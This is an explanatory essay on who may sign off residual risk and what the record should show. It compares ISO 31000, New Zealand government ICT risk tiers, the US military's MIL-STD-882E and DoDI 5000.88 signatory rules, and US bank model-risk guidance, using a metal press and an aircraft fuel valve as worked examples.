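# Accepting residual risk: what the record should contain and who may sign it

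## What does it mean to accept a residual risk?

Risk acceptance is the decision to go ahead with an activity although some danger remains. People face this decision in much of engineering, medicine and finance, where they often cannot remove a hazard without giving up the activity. Many organisations want the decision written down and signed. Some also match the rank of the signatory to the size of the risk, so that a project manager may accept a small risk but only the chief executive may accept a large one. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, make the same kind of decision whenever they release a model that could contribute to severe harm.

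### The terms, on one machine

Suppose a workshop operator feeds steel sheets by hand into a metal press with a heavy ram. A hinged guard covers the opening. A switch stops the ram when the guard is up, but the switch occasionally sticks.

The moving ram is the hazard, which ISO 31073, the risk management vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines as a "source of potential harm". The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted this vocabulary unchanged as *Risk Management* (2022). Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, here a crushed or lost hand. ISO's vocabulary has no entry for severity and uses "consequence" instead. According to the lexicon of OPSS, the British product-safety office, severity relates to the effect a hazard has on a person in a particular scenario, and European guidelines sort injuries into four grades, partly by whether the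 victim can recover. Probability is how likely the harm is, and the risk level combines severity and probability.

Inherent risk is the risk of running the press with no guard. The guard and its switch are the mitigation, which ISO calls risk treatment. Residual risk is the risk that remains once they are in place. Suppose that without the guard an operator's hand would be under the ram at the wrong moment once in 2,000 shifts, and that the switch sticks one time in 100. If the two events are independent, the residual probability is 1/2,000 × 1/100, or one injury in 200,000 shifts. The severity is unchanged, because an operator whose hand is under the ram when the guard fails still loses it. The calculation also overstates the guard's protection, because operators who trust the guard may reach in more often, and a switch that sticks may stay stuck for days.

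Inherent risk is the least settled of these terms. The ISO vocabulary does not define it, and Risktec's *Inherently Confusing*, an article from a safety consultancy, attributes much of the confusion to that omission and advises every organisation to state what it means by the term. It may be unclear, for example, whether "no mitigation" also excludes the operator's training. The New Zealand Government's *ICT Risk Management Guidance*, which covers information and communications technology in public bodies, acknowledges that a rating without controls describes an artificial situation, but keeps the rating because the gap between inherent and residual risk shows how much depends on the controls working.

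Residual risk can include risk that nobody has identified, according to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text. If the press has a worn clutch that lets the ram drop twice, that danger is part of the residual risk whether or not anyone has noticed it. But the same vocabulary defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", and nobody can make an informed decision about a clutch they have never inspected. Read strictly, this definition means that the signatory accepts the risk from the sticking switch but not the risk from the clutch, although the firm runs both. A careful signatory can narrow this gap by asking how thoroughly anyone looked for hazards.

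Not all official bodies define acceptance so strictly. *Risk Acceptance*, a collection of definitions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, quotes the Council of Europe, which defines acceptance as a willingness to live with a risk for the sake of some benefit. It also quotes the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, for which acceptance concerns the communication of residual risks to decision makers. Neither definition requires anyone to make a decision. Under ENISA's wording, an organisation could treat a risk as accepted once it had told the right person about it.

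### Five acts that share a signature block

At least five different acts can end in a signature on the same form. What tells them apart is the effect of a refusal.

| Act | At the press | If that person says no |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending | The safety engineer advises that the risk from the sticking switch is tolerable | The plant manager may overrule the advice |
| Concurring | The head of maintenance formally agrees | The plant manager may not accept the risk |
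| Accepting | The plant manager decides to take the risk | The risk needs more treatment, or the press stays off |
| Approving a release | The production director lets the press start work | The press stands idle, whatever risks anyone has accepted |
| Being notified | The insurer learns of the acceptance afterwards | Nothing changes |

Recommending and concurring look alike on paper, since in both cases an expert writes "agreed". ISO's older *Risk management* vocabulary, Guide 73 (2009), says that consultation affects a decision "through influence rather than power" and is an input to the decision, not a share in making it. The safety engineer has this kind of influence, while the head of maintenance has power, because a refusal from maintenance blocks the acceptance. If the form does not state which role an expert plays, the expert can later claim to have only advised, and the manager can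 claim that the expert agreed.

People also confuse being consulted with deciding. An executive can sit through every meeting about the press without accepting any risk. The New Zealand Government's *Check who can approve the risk level* says that staff who consulted the approver earlier still need that person's final sign-off on the completed assessment. It also warns that signing off a risk assessment does not complete the agency's separate process of certifying and accrediting a system for use. This distinction is close to the one between accepting a risk and approving a release.

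A signature on a risk assessment may show only that the signer was told about the risks. The *Microsoft 365 Security Risk Assessment Report* (2022), from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, has a page headed "Document Approval". On it, a general manager signed a statement that they had been advised of the risks, followed by the words "it is not a commitment to manage the risks that have been identified". The wording is honest, and there may be a good reason for it, since several agencies took part in the assessment and each may have had its own risks to accept. But a reader who saw only the heading and the signature would think the general manager had accepted the risk.

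Release approvals cause the most trouble, because a single approval can contain many acceptances or none. Suppose the workshop's hazard log for the press has twelve entries, including the switch, the noise and a slow leak of hydraulic oil. If the release form lists all twelve and the production director has the authority to accept them, the director's signature accepts all twelve. If the form covers only whether the tests are finished and the operators trained, the same signature explicitly accepts none of them. The press starts either way and the two cases look identical from outside, but in the second the workshop is running twelve risks that no one has decided to take.

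Bundling is sometimes useful, because separate acceptances can hide the total risk. On the invented figures above, a press that runs 750 shifts a year would injure someone about once in 267 years, and a plant manager might accept that. A company with forty such presses runs 30,000 shifts a year and should expect a lost hand roughly every seven years. Forty managers could each accept the very small risk from one press without anyone having accepted the combined risk.

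### What ISO 31000 asks for and what it leaves open

ISO 31000 is the general standard for managing risk in organisations of any size and in any trade. Its current edition, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), presents risk treatment as a loop. An organisation chooses a treatment, carries it out, checks whether it worked and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the organisation treats the risk again. At the press, the workshop fits a guard, finds that the switch sticks, adds a second switch, tests again, and continues until someone decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the standard, the workshop could also scrap the press, buy insurance or choose "retaining the risk by informed decision".

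Accepting a residual risk ends the treatment loop only for the time being. ISO says the organisation should document the remaining risk, monitor and review it, and treat it further where appropriate. Decision makers should know the nature and extent of that risk. If no treatment is available or sufficient, the organisation should still record the risk and keep it under review. An acceptance that nobody reviews does not meet this guidance, however senior the person who signed it.

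The Bureau of Indian Standards text defines risk retention as accepting the potential gain or the burden of loss from a risk. The term suits a firm deciding about its own money, but it fits the press less well, because the firm retains only a compensation claim while the operator bears the injury. Under ISO 31000, which deals with risks that organisations face, an organisation should consider the views of stakeholders, including anyone a decision may affect, but those people have no vote on whether the risk is accepted.

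ISO's vocabulary defines a risk owner as the "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". Authority to manage a risk does not always include authority to accept it. For example, a maintenance chief may have the budget to repair the switch but no right to run the press while it is broken. Under ISO 31000, top management and any oversight body should settle this by assigning authority, responsibility and accountability "at appropriate levels", identifying the risk owners, and making sure that everyone knows who holds which role. The organisation should also work out where and how it makes different types of decisions, and who makes them.

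ISO 31000 does not specify which level of an organization must accept a given risk, or require more senior people to accept higher-rated risks. A firm could follow the standard whether its foreman or its board accepted every risk, provided it had thought about the matter and told its staff. The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, does tie rank to risk, but it serves a single hierarchy. ISO 31000 is written for workshops, charities and ministries alike, so it could hardly name the ranks.

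Auditors also cannot certify a company against ISO 31000, although they can against ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, on the management of AI. The summary of the first edition, ISO (2009), explicitly rules out use for certification. The 2018 edition is titled "Guidelines" and uses "should" throughout, so it contains no requirements to certify against. A company that claims to follow ISO 31000 has therefore told outsiders very little about who in the company may accept which risks.

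ISO's *Risk management* project record shows that a committee draft of the third edition went out for comment on 7 January 2026. The comment period had closed by 1 March. The ISO page for the draft confirms that the finished text will replace the 2018 edition, which was still in force in mid-2026. ISO 31073 has already replaced Guide 73, the earlier vocabulary, which ISO withdrew in November 2023. The new definitions of risk acceptance and residual risk have the same meaning as the old ones.

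### How New Zealand fills the gap

The New Zealand Government bases its ICT risk guidance on ISO 31000 and fills a gap in the standard by asking each public body for a formal escalation process that identifies who may accept a risk, given its residual rating. Strategic and operational risks may follow different escalation routes.

A companion page, the New Zealand Government's *Evaluate the risks to an information system*, gives an example of such a process. It sorts risks into four zones by likelihood and impact. A service or project manager may accept a risk in zone 1, the system's business owner in zone 2, the senior leadership team in zone 3, and the chief executive in zone 4. A business owner who wants to accept a risk in zone 3 or 4 must first inform the senior leadership team or the chief executive, respectively, and get their authorisation.

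The New Zealand Government's *Initial risk ratings* was written for computer systems, but its zones can also be applied to the press. Without a guard, losing a hand is a severe impact with a likelihood of "possible". That combination is in zone 4, so the chief executive would have to sign. The guard reduces the likelihood to "almost never", which moves the risk to zone 3. Adding a third or fourth switch would not lower the rating further. The decision would pass down to the business owner only if the injury became less severe, for example because the ram was too weak to crush bone. In effect, the matrix requires a senior person to decide whether to accept a risk of severe harm, however unlikely that harm is.

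The New Zealand Government's *Using risk scales and matrices* requires the lowest likelihood on the scale to be acceptable even for the highest impact, because otherwise every activity that could end in severe harm would be ruled out. This is sensible for a payroll system. Although the rule looks technical, adopting it is a substantive choice, because it means that no harm on the scale is bad enough to rule out an activity by itself.

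Who may sign also depends on which version of the accident the assessor rates. The Department of Internal Affairs' *Risk Assessment Process* (2014), an older text on information security, tells assessors to use the worst of the impacts they have written down. The current ICT guidance starts from the most probable case. If the most probable accident at the press is a broken finger, a moderate impact, the risk with the guard in place is in zone 2 and the business owner can sign. If the assessor rates the lost hand instead, the risk from the same guarded press is in zone 3.

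Even in New Zealand, the tiers are only an example. The 2014 text tells agencies to adapt its scales or substitute their own, and the current guidance tells them to use their own risk frameworks first. Each agency therefore sets its own ranks.

### Why rank, and why rank is not enough

The most obvious reason for tiers is workload. According to the New Zealand Government page on approvals, it is not practical for chief executives to approve every risk assessment. A tier table does at least as much to keep small risks at lower levels as it does to send big ones up, though it is usually described as a way of doing the second.

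Organisations have three reasons to send large risks to senior people for acceptance. First, senior people have a wider view. A director might oversee forty presses where a plant manager oversees one, and ICT risks in particular often cross departmental boundaries, according to the New Zealand Government guidance. Second, they control resources. A director who can pay for a better guard or shut the line can choose between accepting the risk and reducing it, whereas a foreman who can do neither can only record that the risk exists. Third, they answer for the result. Under the New Zealand guidance, an executive team may delegate the monitoring of a risk but remains accountable for it. Requiring a signature from those accountable prevents them from later claiming that they didn't know about the risk. These reasons are drawn from how organisations work, and neither ISO nor the New Zealand guidance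 offers evidence that firms with tiered sign-off have fewer accidents.

An old objection to this is that senior people do not necessarily understand the risk. The person who understands the switch is the fitter who has freed it with a screwdriver. By the time the matter reaches the director, it may be one coloured square on a chart, and the director accepts the risk on that basis. The New Zealand guidance itself notes that one person very rarely holds all the information needed to manage a risk. Its 2014 predecessor had the business owner rate the risk and the experts supply the information. ISO similarly wants decision makers to receive the assumptions, exclusions and differences of opinion behind an analysis along with the result.

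The security manual of the GCSB, New Zealand's signals-intelligence agency, puts both conditions in one rule. The official who accredits a system must be at least a senior executive and must have an appropriate understanding of the security risks being accepted. This seems the right reply to the objection. When senior people don't understand a risk, it is better to brief the signatory properly, or to give an expert the power to withhold concurrence, than to let the fitter accept the risk of a lost hand on the company's behalf. But the rule depends heavily on what counts as "appropriate", and understanding is much harder to check than a job title.

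Tiers have another weakness that better briefing does not fix. The rating determines who must sign, and in the 2014 process the business owner sets the rating. An owner who wants to avoid involving the leadership team therefore has a reason to rate an impact as moderate. Some rules avoid this problem by ignoring the rating. For systems that hold information restricted to New Zealand eyes, or compartmented for national security, the GCSB's Director-General is the accrediting authority whatever the classification level. Because authority depends on the kind of information, the agency that wants to run the system cannot keep the decision in-house by giving the risk a lower score.

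## How does the US military match the signature to the risk?

The US Department of Defense sets the ranks for accepting risk centrally, whereas New Zealand lets each public body choose its own. The department's rules are in two documents that must be read together. *System Safety* (2012), a technical standard known to engineers as MIL-STD-882E, sets out how to rate hazards. *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), a policy instruction also known as DoDI 5000.88, names the official who must sign at each level of risk.

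### From a hazard to a risk level

MIL-STD-882E covers hardware and software from design to disposal, and its process has eight elements. A programme documents its approach to safety, identifies the hazards, assesses the risk from each, identifies possible mitigations, implements the ones it chooses, verifies that they work, obtains acceptance of the risk, and manages the risk for as long as the system exists. Engineers may repeat some steps. Because acceptance comes seventh, the programme should already have tried to reduce the risk, and should have evidence that the mitigations work, before it asks anyone to sign.

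The standard also ranks the mitigations. Designing the hazard out comes first, followed by design changes that make the accident rarer or milder, engineered devices, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. On the metal press described earlier, the switch that stops the ram is an engineered device, while a notice telling operators to keep their hands clear belongs to the last and weakest group. Programmes should avoid relying on that group alone for hazards in the two highest of the standard's four severity categories:

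| Severity category | Injury or illness | Environmental damage | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | One or more lost work days | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
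| Negligible (4) | No lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

An accident only has to meet one entry in a row to get that row's severity rating. A crash that destroys a $10 million drone and hurts nobody is Catastrophic, and so is an accident that kills one mechanic. The top category has no upper limit, so an explosion that could kill a thousand people gets the same severity rating as the mechanic's death. Losing a hand in the press would be Critical, because it is a permanent partial disability.

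Engineers then choose a probability level. The standard describes each level for both a single item and a whole fleet, because an accident that any one crew will probably never see may still be expected across the fleet. Under the standard, representative data, where they exist, are preferable to verbal descriptions, and the Improbable level is generally below one in a million. That figure needs a unit, such as flight hours or uses, and each programme must document the numerical definitions it applies.

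The matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level:

| Probability, for a single item | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A): likely to occur often in its life | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B): will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C): likely to occur at some time | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
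| Remote (D): unlikely, but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (E): so unlikely that it may never occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated (F): cannot occur | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Engineers refer to a cell by its code, so a Catastrophic hazard with a Remote probability is a 1D. The bottom row is only for hazards that no longer exist, so training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard there. A programme may use a different matrix only if it derives the matrix from the standard's own tables and gets formal approval under its service's policy. Without that rule, a programme could change the matrix to avoid a rating it disliked.

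### Who signs at each level

MIL-STD-882E requires acceptance by the "appropriate authority" and leaves it to policy to say who that is. DoDI 5000.88 supplies the names:

| Risk level | Cells in the matrix | Who accepts | Formal concurrence by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | Component Acquisition Executive or Defense Acquisition Executive | Required |
| Serious | 4 | Program executive officer level | Required |
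| Medium | 8 | Program manager | Not required |
| Low | 3 | Program manager | Not required |

A Component Acquisition Executive heads acquisition for one part of the Department of Defense, such as the Air Force, and the Defense Acquisition Executive heads it for the whole department. A program executive officer oversees a group of related programmes, and a program manager runs one of them. If several services share a programme, the signatories come from the service that leads it.

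These tiers predate the 2020 instruction. *MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012), a conference briefing for defence engineers, quoted the same three tiers from an earlier policy, and a briefing from the defence-industry association NDIA (2015) quoted them from that policy's 2015 edition.

The program manager signs for 11 of the 20 cells where the hazard still exists. The manager's share of actual hazards is probably larger, since mitigation is meant to move hazards towards the lower rows.

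The signatory depends on the risk level, which combines severity and probability. A hazard that often makes people miss a day or two of work is Marginal and Frequent, so the risk is Serious and goes up to the program executive officer. If a hazard could kill an entire crew but is Improbable, the risk is Medium and stays with the program manager. In New Zealand's example for computer systems, by contrast, a severe harm stays with the senior leadership team however unlikely it becomes.

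Almost any aircraft or missile can kill people in many ways, most of them extremely unlikely, and the American arrangement spares executives from having to sign for them all. But it makes who signs depend heavily on the probability estimate, which for rare accidents is usually less reliable than the severity rating. As in New Zealand's 2014 process, where the business owner set the rating, the assessment is also not independent of the people running the programme. Under DoDI 5000.88, the lead systems engineer, who assesses the risks, works for the program manager, who under MIL-STD-882E is accountable for the programme's cost, schedule and performance.

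### One hazard, two ratings

Suppose a fuel valve on a military aircraft can stick and start a fire that would destroy the aircraft and kill the crew. The severity is Catastrophic. To rate the probability, the engineers could use the optional thresholds in the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *The US Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2023). This document supplements Air Force safety rules for the centre, which buys and supports much of the service's equipment. Under its thresholds, an accident is Remote if it happens between one and ten times per million flight hours, and Improbable if it happens less than once per million.

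The engineers first estimate two fires per million flight hours. That makes the hazard a 1D, which is Serious, so the program executive officer must sign and the user must formally concur. The engineers later revise the estimate to 0.9 per million, perhaps because of a new inspection or a more optimistic assumption about how often the valve sticks. A fire would be just as deadly, but the hazard is now a 1E, which is Medium, so the program manager can accept it without anyone else's formal agreement.

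The revision looks less impressive for the fleet as a whole. If 200 aircraft each fly 250 hours a year for 20 years, they fly a million hours in total, and the expected number of lost aircraft falls from 2 to 0.9. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of losing at least one aircraft is still about 59 per cent. For fleets, MIL-STD-882E describes an Improbable accident as "Unlikely to occur, but possible" and says a Remote one "can reasonably be expected to occur". A 59 per cent chance fits the Remote description better, so an engineer using the fleet descriptions would have left the hazard at Remote, and the program executive officer would still have to sign.

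This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and it would take years of flying to show which estimate was right. Even if the fleet flew half its hours without a fire, that would be consistent with either estimate, since the probability of no fires over that period is about 37 per cent at the higher rate and 64 per cent at the lower one.

The re-rating also means that fewer people see the hazard, including many who might have spotted a mistaken rating. Under DoDI 5000.88, programme reviews and decisions to field a system must address the status of every Serious and High risk. They need not address Medium risks, though the program manager still reports on risks and acceptances at technical reviews. At the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, only High and Serious risks require a written safety risk assessment and a review by the centre's safety office, and only those accepted above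 the program manager go into its tracking database.

Some local rules make it harder to re-rate a risk for convenience. The Life Cycle Management Center's program managers may send a risk to a higher signatory than its numbers require, for instance if it is highly visible, but the supplement does not authorize them to send one to a lower signatory. The centre has also found that a rating can depend on whether the analyst considers the engine or the aircraft. A failure that is a Serious risk for a single engine may be only a Medium risk for an aircraft with several. If two directorates disagree about which to use, the safety office decides.

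*The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), the local rules of the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test centre, sets stricter limits on the ratings themselves. The rules put the chance of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1. If a major mitigation depends on a person acting correctly, analysts may therefore rate the accident no lower than Occasional. An analyst at Arnold could not, for example, lower the fuel valve's rating to Improbable by relying on an alert mechanic. Analysts must also explain in writing any claim that mitigation has lowered the severity by more than one category.

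### What must happen besides the signature

MIL-STD-882E requires someone with the right authority to accept a risk before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. A first test flight needs its own acceptance, even if engineers expect to fix the worst problems before the aircraft enters service. According to Gill, this rule is why the 2012 edition dropped the term "residual risk". The standard has three ratings instead. Initial risk is the first assessment of a hazard, and target risk is the level the program manager plans to reach. Event risk is the risk from a specified configuration during a particular event, such as a test or the system's entry into service, so it is in effect the residual risk at that moment.

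The distinction between current and target risk stops a programme from accepting a risk at the level it hopes to reach later. Gill advises that, when a system enters service, the authority should accept each risk at its current level, which matches the target only if all the mitigations are in place and verified. The rule covers only known hazards, so no one signs for an undiscovered fault like the press's worn clutch.

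The user representative is the standard's main check on the acceptance authority. When a system enters service, the representative is a command or agency that the department has formally designated to speak for the users. For other events, such as tests, it is the command or agency responsible for the people, equipment and environment at risk. The representative takes part throughout the system's life and must formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. It must also act at a level equivalent to the acceptance authority's, so that a junior officer does not have to refuse a senior one. On shared programmes, Gill says, each participating service's user representative must concur.

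It is not entirely clear whether the user's representative can veto a risk acceptance by refusing to concur. Under the standard, the representative "shall provide formal concurrence" before the decision, which on a plain reading means that a refusal blocks the acceptance. Gill describes concurrence as a recommendation and adds that the authority can still decide not to accept the risk. That leaves open what happens when the user declines and the authority wants to go ahead, which is the case the safeguard exists for. The standard's wording should prevail, because concurrence would be only advice if the authority could ignore it.

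The representative also speaks for a command, whose interests may differ from those of the individual pilot or mechanic. A commander who badly needs the aircraft may be as eager to accept the risk as the program manager is. Unlike most program managers, though, the commander has to answer to the crews afterwards.

According to Gill, an acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, environment and set of operating limits. A signature accepting the risk of flying an aircraft does not cover a later test of that aircraft with a new weapon under the wing. MIL-STD-882E notes that a single system may need many acceptances over its life, and each goes into the programme's hazard log.

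After a system enters service, accident reports or user feedback may expose a new hazard or show that an old rating was wrong. The standard then requires the proper authority to accept the revised risk, whether it has gone up or down, so even the fuel valve's move to Medium would need the program manager's signature. Gill says that when the risk has gone up, someone must accept it before operations continue, or the fleet must be grounded, which is generally unacceptable to the forces that need it. Acceptance is therefore likely to be the default, and the authority influences the outcome mainly through the conditions it attaches. Gill recommends a fixed period for funding and installing the repair, along with immediate warnings, procedures and training for the crews.

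Operating units also have their own tiers for the risks of a particular mission. In Air Mobility Command, which flies the Air Force's transport and tanker aircraft, a commander accepts an Extremely High operational risk and the supervisor of the activity accepts a Low one, according to The Mobility Forum's *Integrating Risk and Readiness Campaign, Phase Two* (2025). Both systems apply when a fault appears in an aircraft already in service. Gill says the operators' own decision on the risk then serves as the user's concurrence or refusal, while acquisition officials keep the formal authority to accept a system risk.

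### Acceptable means accepted

MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". This definition is circular, so it doesn't help an executive decide whether a risk is acceptable. The standard lets officials accept a risk in any cell of its matrix. In principle, a Component Acquisition Executive could accept a hazard that frequently kills people, as long as the user concurred.

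Under the standard's definition, an investigator could not find after an accident that the right official, properly informed, had accepted an unacceptable risk. The investigator could still show that the rating was wrong, that the user never concurred or that the wrong official signed.

This is reasonable, because the same standard has to serve a training aircraft in peacetime and a weapon that troops urgently need in a war, and a limit that suited the first could be absurd for the second. Any fixed number would also let officials cite it to avoid responsibility, whereas the definition leaves the judgement with a named person. Under the standard, that person's staff should eliminate the hazard if possible and otherwise reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level that cost, schedule and performance allow, although this instruction also relies on the word "acceptable".

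The safeguard therefore lies almost entirely in the procedure, and it is strongest where a second party of equal rank has to agree. No such party has to agree to the risks in the program manager's 11 cells, so a Medium risk is acceptable if the program manager is willing to take it.

The Arnold complex defines acceptable risk in nearly the same words but sets a limit. Its staff may not submit for review any hazard analysis that leaves a High risk to people. Since work there requires an approved analysis, work with that level of risk cannot proceed without a formal exception. A High risk to equipment can still go forward to the complex's commander.

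### How the Air Force adapts the tiers

The Life Cycle Management Center keeps the department's signatories and lets more people see what they sign. Safety staff at higher headquarters can consult its database, which tracks the status of safety risks that program executive officers and the Component Acquisition Executive have accepted. Risks that involve munitions also go to a specialist weapons-safety board. When it is unclear who should sign, the program asks the center's system safety manager, who takes the question to higher headquarters, so the program manager, who has an interest in the answer, does not have to settle it alone.

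The centre uses a separate scale for testing. When a programme office runs its own test, a program manager or squadron commander may approve it if the safety risk is Low, but a Medium-risk test needs the program executive officer's approval and written notice to the centre's commander. According to the supplement, the centre lacks the resources in many areas to manage riskier testing. The tiers therefore depend partly on the centre's capacity, as well as on how bad an accident would be.

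The Arnold complex departs further from the national scheme. It uses its own three-level scale, on which the department's Serious becomes Medium, and the department's Medium and Low both become Low. The complex's commander accepts High risks, the head of a group or division accepts Medium risks, and a squadron head accepts Low risks. No one outside the complex has to agree beforehand, but two higher safety offices are notified within five working days after a High risk is accepted.

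The commander who signed Arnold's rules in May 2026 was a colonel. That colonel accepts High risks at Arnold, while in a weapons programme the top acquisition official of an armed service accepts them. The difference may be justified, because Arnold's rules cover running its own test facilities, which is narrower than designing a weapon that thousands of people will use. But anyone comparing the two organisations' lists of High risks would be comparing risks accepted by people of very different rank.

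Arnold is stricter about how long an approval lasts. Approval lapses after one year for a High risk, two for a Medium risk and three for a Low risk, or sooner if someone modifies the system. The acceptance rule in MIL-STD-882E sets no time limit, so a risk could stay accepted for decades if nothing about it appeared to change.

Arnold also treats a Serious software risk as High, which sends it to the commander, while a Serious risk from other causes goes only to a group or division head. Analysts there rate software by the severity of the possible accident and by how much control the software has. The highest control category covers software that acts on its own, with no planned chance for anyone to detect a problem and intervene. The rating determines how much analysis and testing the software needs. If a program leaves out work required at the High level, it must record the software's contribution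 to risk as High. The program manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting a High risk. This rule makes it harder to get a junior signature by testing less.

### What has changed since 2023

The department issued Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E on 27 September 2023. Hales (2023) explains in another conference briefing, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, that the change was mainly meant to bring in the department's policy on reducing civilian harm. The revised standard defines civilian harm and lists the policy among the requirements that a programme may have to meet. To identify who may sign, it now refers to the "DoDI 5000 series" instead of a single older instruction. Hales does not list any change to the matrix or mention anyone who would represent civilians when an official accepts a risk to them.

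US law requires federal agencies to use non-government standards where practical, so a working group also looked for a replacement. The group found only one of 31 candidates worth evaluating, the industry standard GEIA-STD-0010. It rejected that standard for several reasons, including that it gave too little information on who may accept risks and didn't require approval before exposing people to them. The group considered ten elements essential, one of which included a formal acceptance requirement.

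A full revision, MIL-STD-882F, was still a possibility in October 2024. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that specialists had found 62 gaps in the current standard. The Air Force would write 882F in stages and then begin planning an 882G if the working group recommended a revision and the department's standardisation council approved it. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists Change 1 as the latest version, and Arnold's rules of May 2026 also cite it.

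The officials who sign have changed more than the standard has. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, announced an overhaul of weapons buying, and the services began replacing program executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives". The Air Force now has one for each of its 17 portfolios, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs*. Many of them have only a new title, since most of the first group were already running similar sets of programmes (GovExec, 2026). The Navy set up three more such posts in May 2026, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Advances Acquisition Reform Strategy* (2026).

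DoDI 5000.88 still used the old title in November 2025. It requires a "program executive officer-level" signature for a Serious risk, which could include a successor of similar standing. In the Air Force, the new executive is the obvious candidate.

It is harder to tell who may accept a Serious risk in the Army, because the Army has split the program executive officer's role in two. *Army identifies leadership slate for sweeping acquisition overhaul* (Sherman, 2025) reports that six portfolio executives are to replace a dozen program executive offices. The U.S. Army's *A New Chapter in Army Acquisition* describes a second kind of executive that is also part of the replacement. In the portfolio for missiles and artillery, known as Fires, a lieutenant general holds the upper post. Three executives serve below, one of them a colonel, according to DVIDS's military news release *Portfolio Acquisition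 Fires Activates Three Capability Program Executives (CPEs)*. That colonel could accept a Serious risk if the lower post counts as "program executive officer-level". If only the upper post counts, the lieutenant general would have to accept it, and the user representative who concurs must be of equivalent standing.

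## Who approves a model in a bank?

Banks use calculations, which they call models, to decide how to lend, trade and set aside capital. Many banks require someone to approve a model before anyone relies on it. The main American text on the subject is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, also known as SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve issued on 17 April 2026 with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced guidance from 2011 known as SR 11-7.

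Under the 2026 guidance, a model is a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A formula that estimates how likely a mortgage applicant is to default is a model, but a spreadsheet that adds up last month's missed payments isn't, because it uses no theory. Model risk is the danger of losing money by acting on a model's output. The formula may be wrong, or it may be sound but still lose the bank money because the bank built it using data on salaried borrowers and then applied it to freelancers.

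### From developer to approver

Suppose a bank wants to replace the model it uses to predict mortgage defaults. Developers choose the data and the method, test the new model on loans they did not use to build it, and write down its limitations. The model owner, often someone in the mortgage business, is responsible for how the bank uses it. Validators who had no part in building the model check the reasoning, run their own tests, and recommend for or against using it. The approver, who may be one person or a committee, decides whether the bank may use it. Once the model is in use, staff compare its predicted defaults with actual ones.

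Many banks describe this division of labour as three lines of defence. The first line is the business, which builds or uses the model and owns the risk. The second is the risk-control staff, including the validators, who challenge the business and set limits on it. The third is internal audit, which checks that the first two lines are doing their jobs. The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the full text behind SR 11-7, divided the work in much the same way and told auditors not to duplicate the work of the other two lines. It also said that auditors who had helped to validate models should not help audit the overall system.

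In this arrangement the validator usually makes a recommendation, but the validator's agreement is not required, so the approver can overrule it unless the bank's policy gives validators a veto. According to the Federal Reserve, material risk can remain even after rigorous validation, so whoever approves a model for use is in effect also accepting that risk for the bank. The approver can make an informed decision only after reading the validators' findings.

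### What the current American guidance asks for

The 2026 guidance ties the amount of oversight to a model's materiality, which has two parts, exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output, and a bank can often measure it, for example by the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose matters because models that help to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally count as riskier than others. A mortgage model behind billions of dollars of lending is material on both grounds and warrants rigorous oversight. The bank may only need to list a model that forecasts branch visits, watch its performance and notice if people start using it for something important.

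The guidance also uses the term "inherent risk" to cover a model's complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and gaps in the data, rather than in the usual sense of risk before mitigation. Inherent risk is roughly how likely the model is to be wrong, while materiality is roughly how much an error would matter. The regulators want banks to consider the two together, but supply no matrix for combining them and no list of levels. They also want banks to assess model risk in aggregate, since several models may rely on the same faulty data.

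The main safeguard is effective challenge, which means critical analysis by experts who have the skill to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The last requirement is the hardest to meet. A validator may show convincingly that the mortgage model fails for freelancers, and the mortgage business may still keep using it unchanged. An internal reviewer at an AI developer could end up in the same position.

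The regulators add that the quality of validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness, not on how a bank organises its risk management. That is sensible, because a separate validation department can still be timid or incompetent. But it also gives a bank more room to keep validators close to the people whose work they judge, although the guidance warns about conflicts of interest between the two groups.

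Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but an urgent business need may justify using the model sooner. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the relevant stakeholders and decide on controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. For example, if interest rates jumped and the old mortgage model stopped working, the bank might use the new one only for salaried applicants, cap total lending and have an underwriter check every decision by hand. The guidance does not specify who may declare the need urgent. It also sets no deadline for finishing the validation, so a temporary arrangement could last a long time without departing from the guidance.

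The guidance does not specify how senior the person who approves a model must be. The regulators say that sound governance includes identifying who is responsible for each key activity, but they mention approval only in a remark about monitoring a model before and after the bank approves it. A bank could let a department head approve its most material model and still follow the guidance.

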